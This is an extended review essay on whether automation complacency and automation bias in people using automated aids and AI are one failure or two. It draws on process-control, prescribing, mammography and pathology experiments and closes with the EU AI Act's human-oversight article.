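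All four experiments also came from one laboratory, and most participants were engineering students. The researchers thought the students were fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, and trained them for hours, longer than most laboratory studies do. But the students did not have years of experience as operators, and their mistakes put no real spacecraft at risk.

"Attention" is also a rather broad cause. The people who left out control actions on the most complicated faults may have decided that the actions took too long, while those who opened a reading and didn't take it in had presumably not decided anything. Both gave the system less attention than the task required, but a rule that operators must open every reading would help only with omitted readings, not with the students who opened them all and still got the nitrogen flow wrong.

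A more direct test of a shared cause would be to take away the other tasks, which eliminated nearly all missed failures in the 1993 monitoring experiment. If the same competition for attention leads people to follow wrong advice, most commission errors should also disappear when checking the diagnosis is their only task. Manzey's group could not test this in these experiments, because participants always had to record the carbon dioxide level and click on the icon as well.

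## Tests of whether the two failures come apart, 2004 to 2026

Medical experiments come close to this test, because clinicians often make a single decision with an automated aid. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, as summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer in scans and interpreting heart tracings. If having only one task prevents complacency but not automation bias, the two failures respond differently to the same condition, which would be better evidence that they are distinct than a difference in how often each occurs.

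### Errors with nothing else to do

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked students in their last two years of medical school to prescribe drugs for fictional patients on a simulated computer system. One drug on each patient's list could seriously harm that patient. In some scenarios the system correctly warned about it. In others the system failed to warn about the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one, so a student could make both an omission error and a commission error with the same patient. In the remaining scenarios the alerts were off. The students could open a drug reference at any time. The experimenters told them the alerts might be wrong and they should believe the reference if the two disagreed.

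The students had no time limit and no second task, although the experimenters interrupted them in some scenarios. They still made more errors of both kinds with faulty alerts than with no alerts. Neither interruptions nor longer lists of drugs made a difference to these errors.

This is hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It suggests that having too much to do is not the only reason people neglect to check. But it doesn't separate the two failures, because the students made both omission and commission errors.

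One such reason is the work involved in checking. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, a person with no other tasks could catch a failure by glancing at a gauge. A student checking a prescription had to open the drug's entry, read it, compare it with the patient's history, and then do the same for the next drug. People may skip work like that even when they have time for it. Lyell and Coiera had a similar idea, since their review's title pairs automation bias with "verification complexity".

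The prescribing system also logged what the students looked up in the drug reference. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed these logs for 120 students. In scenarios where students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when the alerts were off, 26.6% when the alerts were faulty and 18.2% when they were correct. Fewer students opened the entry for the dangerous drug when the system failed to warn them about it than when the alerts were off.

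Both kinds of error were more common among students who had not opened the relevant entry. Students who made omission errors also spent a smaller share of their time reading than those who didn't (24.7% against 28.4%), and with faulty alerts the same was true of commission errors (23.6% against 29.7%). A single habit of checking less would explain these results. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had put the two kinds of error in separate scenarios, because a student who hurried through one scenario could make both errors, and it would be impossible to tell from her reading time which error the hurrying had affected.

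The longer lists also complicate the link between checking and error. With eight drugs to prescribe instead of three, students spent 19.5% of their time reading, down from 33.6%. They took about twice as long over the task, so by a rough calculation they read for about a minute in both cases, or about 8 seconds per drug instead of 18. Yet they made no more automation bias errors, perhaps because they were just as likely to open the entry that mattered.

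One result from the prescribing experiment does distinguish the two errors. In a 2018 analysis, which Lyell and colleagues summarise, students who made omission errors had a lower cognitive load (the task took them less mental effort) than students who did not. There was no such difference for commission errors. A single process could still produce this result. A student who obeys a false alert has to read it and decide what to do, which takes some thought even if she never opens the reference, whereas a student who overlooks a dangerous drug because no alert appeared has nothing extra to think about.

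### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two failures directly, treating missing advice as a test of complacency and incorrect advice as a test of automation bias. Participants ran a process-control simulation, and all but a control group had an aid that helped them diagnose faults. The aid worked perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning, disappearing for one group and giving a wrong answer to another.

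Using separate groups improved on earlier comparisons. Someone who has just seen an aid fail in one way will be more suspicious when it fails in another, so the second failure isn't a fair test.

People diagnosed faults faster and more accurately with the working aid, and had a lower workload. When the aid failed, they got worse on all three measures. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid disappeared took longer to diagnose the fault and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues took as a sign of complacency. They concluded that wrong advice was the more serious problem and recommended that aids show when their advice is less certain.

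The same team, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, studied the effect of time of day in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They had 49 people use AutoCAMS, the life-support simulation from Manzey's laboratory. On average, 89% of participants' repair orders were correct when the aid was right, 17% when it gave a wrong diagnosis and 66% when it gave none. The oxygen or nitrogen level stayed outside its safe range for an average of 85 seconds with correct advice, 177 with wrong advice and 130 with no advice.

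The 17% figure doesn't measure how many people saw through the wrong advice, because a person who followed it, saw that the fault remained, and then sent the correct order would score 50%. Everyone also received the wrong advice first and the missing advice second, so they had a recent reason to be careful when the advice was missing. This may have made missing advice look less harmful than it is, although Wickens's separate groups showed a gap in the same direction.

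Even a very large gap would not show that two processes are at work. Suppose an operator gets 66% of faults right when she diagnoses them herself, and she checks the aid's diagnosis 26% of the time and otherwise accepts it. If the aid gives no diagnosis, she diagnoses the fault herself and is right 66% of the time. If the aid is wrong, she is right only when she checks and then diagnoses the fault correctly, or 0.26 × 0.66 = 17% of the time. One tendency to skip checks therefore reproduces both results, so the gap can come entirely from what each machine failure leaves the person to do. This isn't evidence that there is only one process, because some rate of checking would fit almost any such pair of figures.

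Missing advice is also a doubtful test of complacency. In Clegg's experiment, an alarm turned red whenever there was a fault, and people took their first diagnostic step within about seven seconds on average. They knew that something was wrong and that the aid had not identified the fault. In the omission errors Mosier and Skitka described, the lack of a warning from the aid suggests that everything is fine. Clegg's participants may have done worse without advice because they had not kept track of the system beforehand, which would be complacency, or because they had little practice diagnosing faults alone.

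Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, tried to make people more attentive with instructions about engagement and accountability. The instructions made little difference when the aid first failed. This could mean that inattention wasn't the main reason, but the instructions may not have made people more attentive. Skitka's instruction to verify likewise had no effect on her students' errors.

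The time-of-day experiment was more successful at changing how much people checked. Participants used the simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., and the morning group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, apparently to compensate for being tired. They also took more diagnostic steps when the advice was wrong than when it was right, while the afternoon group took the same number in both cases. Clegg and colleagues called the afternoon group's behaviour complacency, although the paper with Wickens as first author associates wrong advice with automation bias.

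The early group's extra checks did not make its repairs significantly more accurate. If people followed wrong advice only because they checked too little, the extra checks should have improved accuracy at least somewhat. But each group had only about two dozen people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The best evidence for two processes would be a condition that changes one type of error but not the other. Seeing missed alarms during training did this in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. A single process could still explain this result if people apply it separately to each of the machine's functions. But that makes the single-process theory harder to test, because almost any difference between the two errors could then be explained as a difference between functions.

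### Cancers the software did not mark

Breast-screening software is a better example of misleading silence, because a clinician may take an unmarked mammogram to be normal. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 trained readers the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer. Of the 30 cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly in ten, marked only the wrong area in 11 and marked nothing in nine.

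The readers recalled so few of the women with cancer that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too difficult. The researchers then asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the software.

| Case | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong area | 53% | 66% |
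| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was for unmarked cancers, which readers with the software recalled less than half as often as readers without it. Many of these cancers were hard to see, and six of the 30 may have been invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six raised the recall rates for unmarked cancers to 33% with the software and 54% without it, so difficulty can't account for the gap.

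False marks had no clear effect on whether readers recalled healthy women. If anything, readers with the software were less likely to recall a healthy woman whose mammogram it had marked. The harm here seems to have come from missing marks, unlike in the process-control experiments, where wrong advice did more harm than missing advice.

A single psychological process could explain this reversal. The process-control aid identified a fault and gave instructions for dealing with it. The screening software only marked areas to examine, and in earlier evaluations it placed about two marks per case. Readers who had used it before knew that most marks were false, whereas an unmarked mammogram was rarer and more reassuring. People who trusted each signal roughly as much as its reliability justified would err after advice from the process-control aid and after the screening software left a mammogram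 unmarked. Alberdi and colleagues also weren't trying to test false marks, and deliberately kept them about as common as in an earlier clinical trial of the software.

All 20 readers with the software had taken part in that trial. In each of its 60-case sets, at most two of the unmarked cases were cancers and at least six were not, so no more than a quarter of the unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, a third were (9 of 27). The researchers had tried to hide the change, and several readers did not notice it. The readers' reliance on missing marks may therefore have been more reasonable in the earlier trial than in the new set.

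The comparison is also weaker because the researchers could not assign readers to the two conditions at random. Readers with the software made fewer recalls in every category, even when it had correctly marked the cancer, so some of them may just have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers but 9 for correctly marked ones.

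Alberdi and colleagues suggested two ways in which a missing mark could mislead a reader. She might stop searching too early and never see the cancer, which would be complacency. Or she might see something suspicious but decide it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Both would also lead to fewer unnecessary recalls of healthy women, so the percentages can't show which one occurred.

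Data from the earlier trial give some support to the second explanation. Fifty readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the software, and they changed their decision about 28% of the time. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move towards not recalling her when they used it, and the absence of marks may have reassured them. Experts sometimes change their minds about the same case for no particular reason, but the researchers found no such systematic shift for women with cancer.

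In their 2004 paper, Alberdi and colleagues thought complacency was likely to explain at least some of the missed cancers. By 2009 they were more sceptical, writing that the effects they had found "could not be attributed to complacency". They also suggested that a reader using the software may raise her threshold for recalling a patient. She might otherwise recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious feature, to be safe, but with the software she may wait to see whether it marks the feature before deciding.

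That reader was still looking, and may have examined the feature carefully, but she gave it less weight because the software didn't mark it. Manzey's group described such discounting as a cause of commission errors, but here it causes an omission error. So not every omission error can be classed as complacency, or every commission error as automation bias.

### Following the aid after seeing the evidence

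Most of the results so far fit a single process, in which people check less because an aid seems to make checking unnecessary. This explanation must allow that they may check less to save effort as well as to free attention for other tasks. It less easily explains why some people follow the aid even after seeing the evidence against it.

Lyell's prescribing experiment seems to have included many such people. Of the students who opened the entry for the drug with the false alert, 45.9% still refused to prescribe it. In Manzey's laboratory, by contrast, nearly everyone who could recall the contradictory readings rejected the aid's diagnosis. But a student could open a drug's entry without learning what it said. To dismiss a false alert, she had to be sure that no warning in a long entry applied to her patient, which is harder than finding a warning that is there. She may also have thought that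 leaving out a safe drug was a smaller mistake than prescribing a dangerous one.

Such a figure can be misleading, as the omission errors show. With faulty alerts, 46% of students missed the dangerous drug despite opening its entry, but so did 35% with the alerts off. Much of what looks like deference to the software may therefore be ordinary difficulty in reading a drug reference. There is no comparable figure for commission errors, because students without alerts had no false alert to follow. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the students looked at the entries without taking them in. The logs are consistent with that, but also with the students having understood the entries and believed the alerts anyway.

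Radiologists have less opportunity to skip the evidence, because reading the image is their whole task. A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

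Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no comparison with unaided radiologists. The differences probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because some radiologists would have rated the same mammograms wrongly on their own.

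Some of these radiologists may have paid less attention to the image once they had a suggestion. But all three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, and the most experienced resisted wrong ones much better. Experienced radiologists may have more confidence in their own reading when it conflicts with the system's, or they may recognise a wrong suggestion with less effort, which would fit an account based on attention. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

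Inattention explains an error less well when the person had already reached the right answer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) reports that incorrect AI prompts have led clinicians in radiology and pathology to reverse correct diagnoses. A pathologist who gives up a correct diagnosis has usually seen enough evidence to make it, so telling her to look at the slide would not address the mistake. She may still have given too little thought to why the AI disagreed.

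Wrong reversals don't prove bias by themselves, because a pathologist who sensibly defers to a more accurate AI will sometimes give up a right answer. To judge whether she gives the AI too much weight, a researcher also has to count the cases in which it corrected her. An experimenter can count both by recording a person's judgement before and after the advice, rather than only the final answer.

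Eye-tracking might show whether people who defer to an aid have decided to do so. Wickens and Dixon, cited in Alberdi's 2009 paper, argue that operators knowingly choose to depend on an unreliable aid so that they can concentrate on other work. Yetgin, Jensen and Shaft (2015), in *Complacency and Intentionality in IT Use and Continuance*, compared what users of a decision aid said about their use of it with where they looked. They concluded that people use such aids less intentionally than most theories assume, and can be complacent even when they know the recommendations are inaccurate. Overtrust therefore can't have misled all of these users, or all of Skitka's students, who followed an aid they rated poorly.

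Yetgin and colleagues used "complacency" for people receiving recommendations, and other researchers have used "automation bias" for a lack of checking. *Check the box!* (2023), on software that helps employers screen job applicants, measures automation bias by how intensively people verify the software's output, and found that this affected the quality of their decisions. Manzey's group had used much the same measure for complacency. Studies that use different names for the same measure can't show whether the two failures are distinct, even when their results agree.

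Language models have made it more important to know whether people checked a system's answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised study in which physicians using a language model for diagnosis showed automation bias, even when the model was wrong. A physician who made a wrong diagnosis could have accepted the model's answer without checking it, or checked it and found its reasoning more convincing than her own.

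A language model may make the second mistake more likely because it can give reasons for its answer. A warning light offers no reason to dismiss a gauge that contradicts it, but a language model may give a physician a fluent explanation of why a symptom that doesn't fit its diagnosis doesn't matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such language increases automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly. If explanations do increase the bias, physicians could read everything relevant, spend longer on the case than they would have alone, and still accept the model's wrong diagnosis.

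## One name or two: the arguments since 2012

A physician who reads everything relevant and still accepts a wrong diagnosis was not complacent in the sense of the 1993 experiments, because she checked. Many recent authors would nevertheless give her the same label as a physician who never opened the patient's notes. Some think the two physicians made the same mistake, but more often the shared label is just a convention.

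### How the terms merged

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey could still write in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that researchers had typically considered the two failures separately. But the vocabulary was already loose, and researchers also called the harm that computer aids can do "over-reliance", "automation dependence" or even "confirmation bias".

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) then reviewed the evidence, mainly for health care, in another paper called *Automation bias*. They defined the term as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". Unlike Mosier and Skitka's definition, theirs doesn't mention cues or information seeking, so it covers both a pilot who stops watching the autopilot and one who obeys a false fire warning. Lyell and Coiera likewise used "automation bias" for both failures in their 2017 review.

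*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. Romeo and Conti acknowledge that some researchers stress that the two failures arise in different circumstances, while others stress how much they overlap. They follow earlier reviews in treating the terms as interchangeable "for simplicity".

This is a problem because they searched databases for "automation bias", "over-reliance" and "cognitive bias", but not "complacency". They also checked the reference lists of the studies they included, which may have turned up some complacency research, but a study that used only that word was less likely to be included. Their conclusions about causes and remedies are therefore mostly about automation bias, and apply to complacency only by the convention.

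Merging the terms makes more sense when searching for studies than when drawing conclusions from them. Researchers use both terms for the same behaviour, so a reviewer must search for both to find all the studies, but she can still report separately what each study measured. When Skitka taught students about over-reliance, they obeyed about a third fewer wrong instructions but made no fewer omission errors. A review that pooled the two kinds of error would report a weak remedy for "automation bias" in general, when the lesson worked fairly well against the first kind and had no effect on omissions.

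Researchers who keep both terms disagree about which failure leads to the other. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe automation bias as a tendency to defer to a system, and complacency as what clinicians do or fail to do as a result. They think employers can reduce complacency without curing an innate bias, for example by making clinicians more accountable or lightening their mental load. Romeo and Conti, drawing on later work by Wickens, reverse the order. In their account, a busy person shifts attention to manual tasks and neglects the automation, which leads directly to automation bias.

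Neither paper tests the order of events it proposes. Saadeh's version does need two names, because if complacency and automation bias were the same thing, nobody could reduce complacency without changing automation bias. But it resembles the older distinction between complacency potential and actual complacency, with "automation bias" as the new name for the potential.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) comes close to swapping the two terms. In the text, clinicians with automation bias accept a system's guidance and stop searching for confirming evidence. Complacency is a related failure to catch a usually reliable system's errors, most likely when someone is multitasking or near the end of a shift. In the summary table, however, complacency means giving a system's predictions more weight than they deserve. Most people who separate the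 terms would roughly reverse this usage, calling the failure to search "complacency" and the excess weight "bias".

None of this is evidence that the failures are the same. The 2010 model was a serious attempt to unite them based on evidence, and its conclusion was only that they overlap. A review that treats the terms as synonyms goes beyond that conclusion.

### Arguments for one name

One argument for treating complacency and automation bias as one problem is that they occur under the same conditions. People miss more automation failures and follow more bad automated advice when they are overloaded or tired. This is weak evidence, because overloaded and tired people do most things worse.

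The reliability of the system and the difficulty of checking it are better evidence, since they bear directly on whether someone relies on a machine. Bailey and Scerbo's *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. People monitored worse when the system was more reliable, and also when the monitoring required more thought. Romeo and Conti report a matching result from Lyell and Coiera's review of decision aids, in which people were more likely to trust an aid too much if its output was hard to verify.

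Bailey and Scerbo also found that people monitored the system less well as they gained experience with it. This supports the loop in the 2010 model, in which uneventful experience leads people to check less. The life-support experiments had barely supported that loop. But Bagheri and Jamieson found that monitoring improved over time in the data to which they applied their sampling model, so it is not yet clear when the loop operates, even for monitoring alone.

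The conditions don't match completely. Having no other task nearly eliminated missed failures in the 1993 study but did not prevent prescribing errors. If that is only because prescriptions took more work to check, the difference is between the tasks, not between two kinds of human failure.

The overlap in omission errors is harder to dismiss. Both "complacency" and "automation bias" describe the controllers who looked less at the radar and missed a conflict their aid had not flagged, and no further fact about them seems to make one term right and the other wrong. The two terms refer to the same thing when an omission results from not looking.

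The two terms are not necessarily synonyms everywhere. Some authors make them equivalent by broadening one of them. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* says that the over-reliance involved in complacency can lead to errors of both omission and commission. It also applies the term to people who have lost track of what the automation is doing, and to people whose skills have faded by the time it hands control back to them. A term this broad will overlap with almost any problem people have with machines.

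Others point out that complacency and automation bias are both forms of over-reliance. This is true, but the field already has the word "over-reliance" for the wider class. Using "automation bias" for over-reliance in general would duplicate that term and leave one specific form of over-reliance without its own name.

The most practical argument is that an observer usually can't tell from the result which failure occurred. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment with limited information about the area. They had to keep in touch with command and watch for threats while a software agent recommended routes. The experimenters called accepting a wrong recommendation "complacent behavior" and used eye tracking to find out whether wrong acceptances came from complacency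 or from processing the information incorrectly.

So the experiment used "complacent" both for an outcome and for one of its two possible causes. If eye movements showed that a participant had examined everything but misunderstood it, the participant's "complacent behavior" would not be due to complacency. A neutral phrase for the outcome, such as "accepted a wrong recommendation", would avoid this. Such phrases are useful when an investigator knows only the outcome, because causes are hard to infer from outcomes, but that difficulty does not justify giving different causes the same name.

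### Whether trust unites them

A more ambitious argument is that both failures come from the operator's attitude. On this view, busy people neglect an automated task only if they already believe the machine can manage without them, so the apparent shortage of attention is really an excess of trust. Automation bias is then the same overtrust applied to advice. Parasuraman and Manzey seem to support this when they describe both failures as responses "induced by overtrust" (a passage that Jovchevski and colleagues quote), but attention has the central role in their own model.

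If this is right, people should neglect only machines they trust. Two earlier results count against that. People in the 1993 experiment monitored even the poor software badly, and Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions from an aid they underrated.

Studies that measured trust and monitoring together are more favourable. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that as reliability went up, trust rose and monitoring got worse. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, adds that operators who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were poorer monitors overall. The dissertation appears to describe the same two studies as the 2007 paper, so it isn't a second confirmation. An earlier process-control experiment, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*,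 also found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. They used automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it.

However, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the correlations between how much people trust automation and how much they depend on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so a more trusting person does not necessarily rely on the machine more. Slides published by the National Academies group complacency and automation bias under trusting a machine "more than you should", but also warn against using trust as a stand-in for dependence, because the two are often only weakly correlated.

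These findings are compatible. Suppose ten operators use a poor system and then a good one. On average, they rate their trust in the poor system at 4 out of 10 and check it 20 times an hour, and they rate their trust in the good one at 8 and check it 10 times an hour. Trust rises as checking falls, as in Bailey and Scerbo's studies. But the operators who rate the good system at 9 may check it as often as those who rate it at 7. The improvement in reliability could have raised trust and reduced checking separately. For instance, an operator might check less because she has learned that checks rarely find anything, however she rates her trust.

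The argument from attitude requires only that some minimum of trust is necessary for neglect, so a low correlation doesn't refute it. If nearly everyone in a study trusts the system enough to leave it alone, differences in trust above that level may not affect neglect. Cases where the same people show trust without neglect, or the reverse, are a better test. Students in one of the life-support experiments kept checking after their trust in the aid had recovered, and Yetgin and colleagues found users who were complacent about an aid they knew to be inaccurate.

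Trust probably contributes to both failures. Even if it were the only cause, that would not make them one failure, just as flooded cellars and washed-out roads need different names even when the same heavy rain causes both.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues make the most developed case for distinguishing complacency from automation bias, on both moral and psychological grounds. They start from two familiar explanations of automation bias, that people are saving effort and that they trust the machine too much, and note that a person who overtrusts a machine may well have looked at the contrary evidence first.

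They therefore distinguish weak automation bias (not checking) from strong automation bias (seeing the contrary evidence and following the machine anyway). Either kind can occur when the machine gives no alert as well as when it gives advice. They associate the weak kind, which resembles complacency, with negligence, because someone who did not check meant no harm but should have known better, given what was available to her and the duties of her job.

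They regard the strong kind as deference, which means treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. They think deference is wrong when the stakes are high because the operator fails in her duty to exercise human judgement and compromises her own autonomy. She sometimes acts on beliefs that she could easily see are inconsistent, and deference may also undermine her capacity to revise her beliefs. A workplace that cultivates overtrust can leave her unable to see herself as someone entitled to decide. They consider this last argument about autonomy stronger than the others, which apply only to some cases or under certain conditions.

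They accept that deference may be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at a task that people can't verify, and that human intervention might then even be undesirable. They also set aside deference caused by institutional pressure. In one survey they cite, Canadian judges and lawyers often doubted that tools such as COMPAS, which estimates whether an offender will reoffend, were particularly reliable. They still preferred to use the tools because this reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes outside the recommendations of NarxCare, another risk-scoring system, may be flagged as an overprescriber and could lose her licence.

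These examples make it hard to diagnose strong automation bias from behaviour. A judge who overtrusts the software and a judge who is protecting his career both see the contrary evidence and follow the score. A complete record of what each read would not distinguish them, and the second has good reason to say that the score convinced him.

Some people in the life-support experiments also fit neither category. They opened the relevant reading but could not say afterwards what it showed. They don't fit the weak category because they tried to verify the diagnosis, or the strong one because they weren't aware of any contradiction. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that attending to evidence can range from registering it to weighing it carefully, but someone who took in the wrong value has not even registered it.

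Their main illustration of the weak kind, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, is not a pure case either. Many of the students who followed a false alert had opened the reference entry for that drug, and some may have believed the software over the reference.

### Can the deference be rational?

One objection to the idea of strong automation bias is that deferring to the AI may simply be good sense. Jovchevski and colleagues take their example from a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and with an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, about 7% of assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make such cases more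 common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

A sceptic can reply that nobody controlled for how confident the experts were. An expert who is unsure of her estimate and has had good experience with the AI may be right to prefer its answer. If every such case is rational, strong automation bias would include only people who follow a machine they feel sure is wrong, and there may be hardly any of those.

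Jovchevski and colleagues first answer that trust is miscalibrated if it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure the user is. This is correct as a definition, but it doesn't justify counting the 38 cases. The experts could not know in advance which switches would help, and a sensible policy of deferring when unsure will sometimes replace a good estimate with a bad one. In the earlier engine example, a pilot who rightly followed the more accurate aid still shut down the wrong engine about one time in six.

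Judging whether the experts deferred too readily requires looking at all 67 switches together. If the switches were independent and each was as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The size of the errors also matters, as do the cases in which an expert kept her own estimate and the AI's was better. On the counts alone, deferring had no obvious benefit, but it is also hard to show that the experts were biased.

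The second answer is more persuasive. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer assessing a small-business owner whose income is irregular but legitimate. The officer thinks the applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that people with this kind of income were underrepresented in the system's data, but he follows the rating because the system has generally been accurate.

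His low confidence does not excuse him, because he ignored a specific reason to doubt the system in this case. Jovchevski and colleagues say that he was biased if his decision proves incorrect, but that condition seems unnecessary. He would have reasoned just as badly if the applicant had turned out to be a bad risk. If an error is required, whether a person has lapsed depends on what happens afterwards, which is also the problem with the 2010 definition of complacency.

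Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that answers the sceptic more directly. Participants played a six-round game in which they judged from a partner's earlier choices whether the partner was likely to cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. In the fourth round, after making their judgment, some received advice that the experimenters attributed to an AI or a human expert. Among those who had judged their partner "very likely" not to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when told that an AI advised it. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

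These players had formed a fairly firm judgement before they saw the advice, so low confidence is a less convincing explanation than for the pathologists. The comparison with expert advice also suggests that the AI label made the difference. Players could still reasonably have followed the advice if they had grounds to think the AI had information that the partner's record did not show. More than half of them kept to their own judgement, so strong automation bias was not the usual response even here.

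The objection narrows the category but does not eliminate it. Someone who saw contrary evidence and followed the machine counts as biased only if she gave that evidence less weight than it deserved, considering how accurate the machine was and anything she knew about its limits in that case. By this standard, the loan officer was biased, some of Klingbeil's players probably were, and the data on the pathologists are not good enough to tell.

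### Four ways to draw the line

Authors who keep two names have distinguished them in at least four ways. The older research traditions divided by the person's role, using "complacency" for supervisors and "automation bias" for people taking advice. Some authors divide by type of error, and others, like Wickens and colleagues, by whether the machine's advice was missing or wrong. The work of Jovchevski and colleagues suggests dividing by what the person did with the evidence, if one calls their weak kind of automation bias "complacency" and keeps "automation bias" for the strong kind.

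The driver in the opening example missed her exit when her navigation aid fell silent, and later followed its instruction to turn left into a one-way street. The four lines classify her mistakes as follows.

| What the line depends on | Complacency | Automation bias | Missed exit | Wrong left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Supervising a system | Taking its advice | Either, since she was doing both | Automation bias |
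| The type of error | Omission | Commission | Complacency | Automation bias |
| What the machine did | Gave no advice | Gave wrong advice | Complacency | Automation bias |
| What the person did with the evidence | Did not look for it | Saw it and gave it too little weight | Complacency if she never looked at the exit sign, automation bias if she read it and dismissed it | Complacency if she never looked at the no-entry sign, automation bias if she read it and dismissed it |

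The first three lines agree on the left turn and nearly agree on the exit, but their results differ when the story changes slightly. If the car is steering itself and turns into the one-way street while she watches, her mistake is complacency by the first line, because her role is now supervision. It is also complacency by the second, because failing to step in is most naturally an omission. By the third it is automation bias, because the machine did the wrong thing instead of nothing.

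Or suppose the aid announces near the motorway exit that it has lost its signal, and she misses the exit because she hasn't been keeping track of where she is. This is complacency by the third line, because the advice was missing. It is not an omission error in Mosier and Skitka's sense by the second line, because she knew the aid had stopped working and did not take its silence to mean that all was well. People in Clegg's fault-diagnosis experiment were in much the same position when their aid gave no diagnosis.

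The fourth line conflicts with the second and third even on the original story. If the driver turned left without looking for a sign, her error is automation bias under the second and third lines but complacency under the fourth. If she read the exit sign but assumed that the aid would have alerted her if this were her exit, her error is complacency under the second and third lines but automation bias under the fourth. A mammogram reader who notices a suspicious area but dismisses it because the software left it unmarked is in the same position as the driver who dismissed the exit sign.

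The first three lines are useful because a person's role is known before anything goes wrong, the type of error is easy to record, and an experimenter can control what the machine does. But a driver who has stopped reading signs behaves the same way whether her aid then gives no instruction or a bad one, and her lapse would have a different name in each case under the second and third lines. Only the fourth line depends on what she did, so it is the best guide to what might have prevented the mistake.

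The fourth line is also the hardest to apply. An investigator needs to know what the person looked at, what she took in and how much it should have counted, and will seldom know all three outside a laboratory. This line would also rename much of what researchers have published as automation bias. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and all of them showed automation bias if the term is defined by type of error. Under the fourth line, six of them were complacent, only one showed automation bias, and neither term fits the four who looked at the information but did not take it in.

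## What the choice of term changes in the oversight of AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, mentions automation bias but not complacency. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in education, credit scoring and asylum cases.

### A bias in the statute book

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced by a high ...". The term "automation bias" follows in brackets. The clause applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

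Whether this covers a missed silent failure depends on what counts as "output". Suppose an AI screens benefit claims for mistakes. If it labels every claim "query" or "clear", a wrong "clear" is an output, and the clause covers a reviewer who relies on it. If it only lists the claims to query, a lawyer would have to argue that leaving a claim off the list is also an output. If the software stops reading new claims and nobody notices, there is no output to rely on. The reviewer may have made the same mistake of not looking at the claims in all three cases.

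Another clause of Article 14 fills most of this gap by requiring the provider to enable overseers to "duly monitor" the system's operation, including to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". So the law covers both monitoring and taking advice, but its only warning about human weakness concerns relying on output. A provider who read the two clauses narrowly could warn overseers about bad recommendations without mentioning that people tend to stop watching.

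A fuller warning might not achieve much. In the closest test of the awareness duty, Skitka's lesson on over-reliance reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

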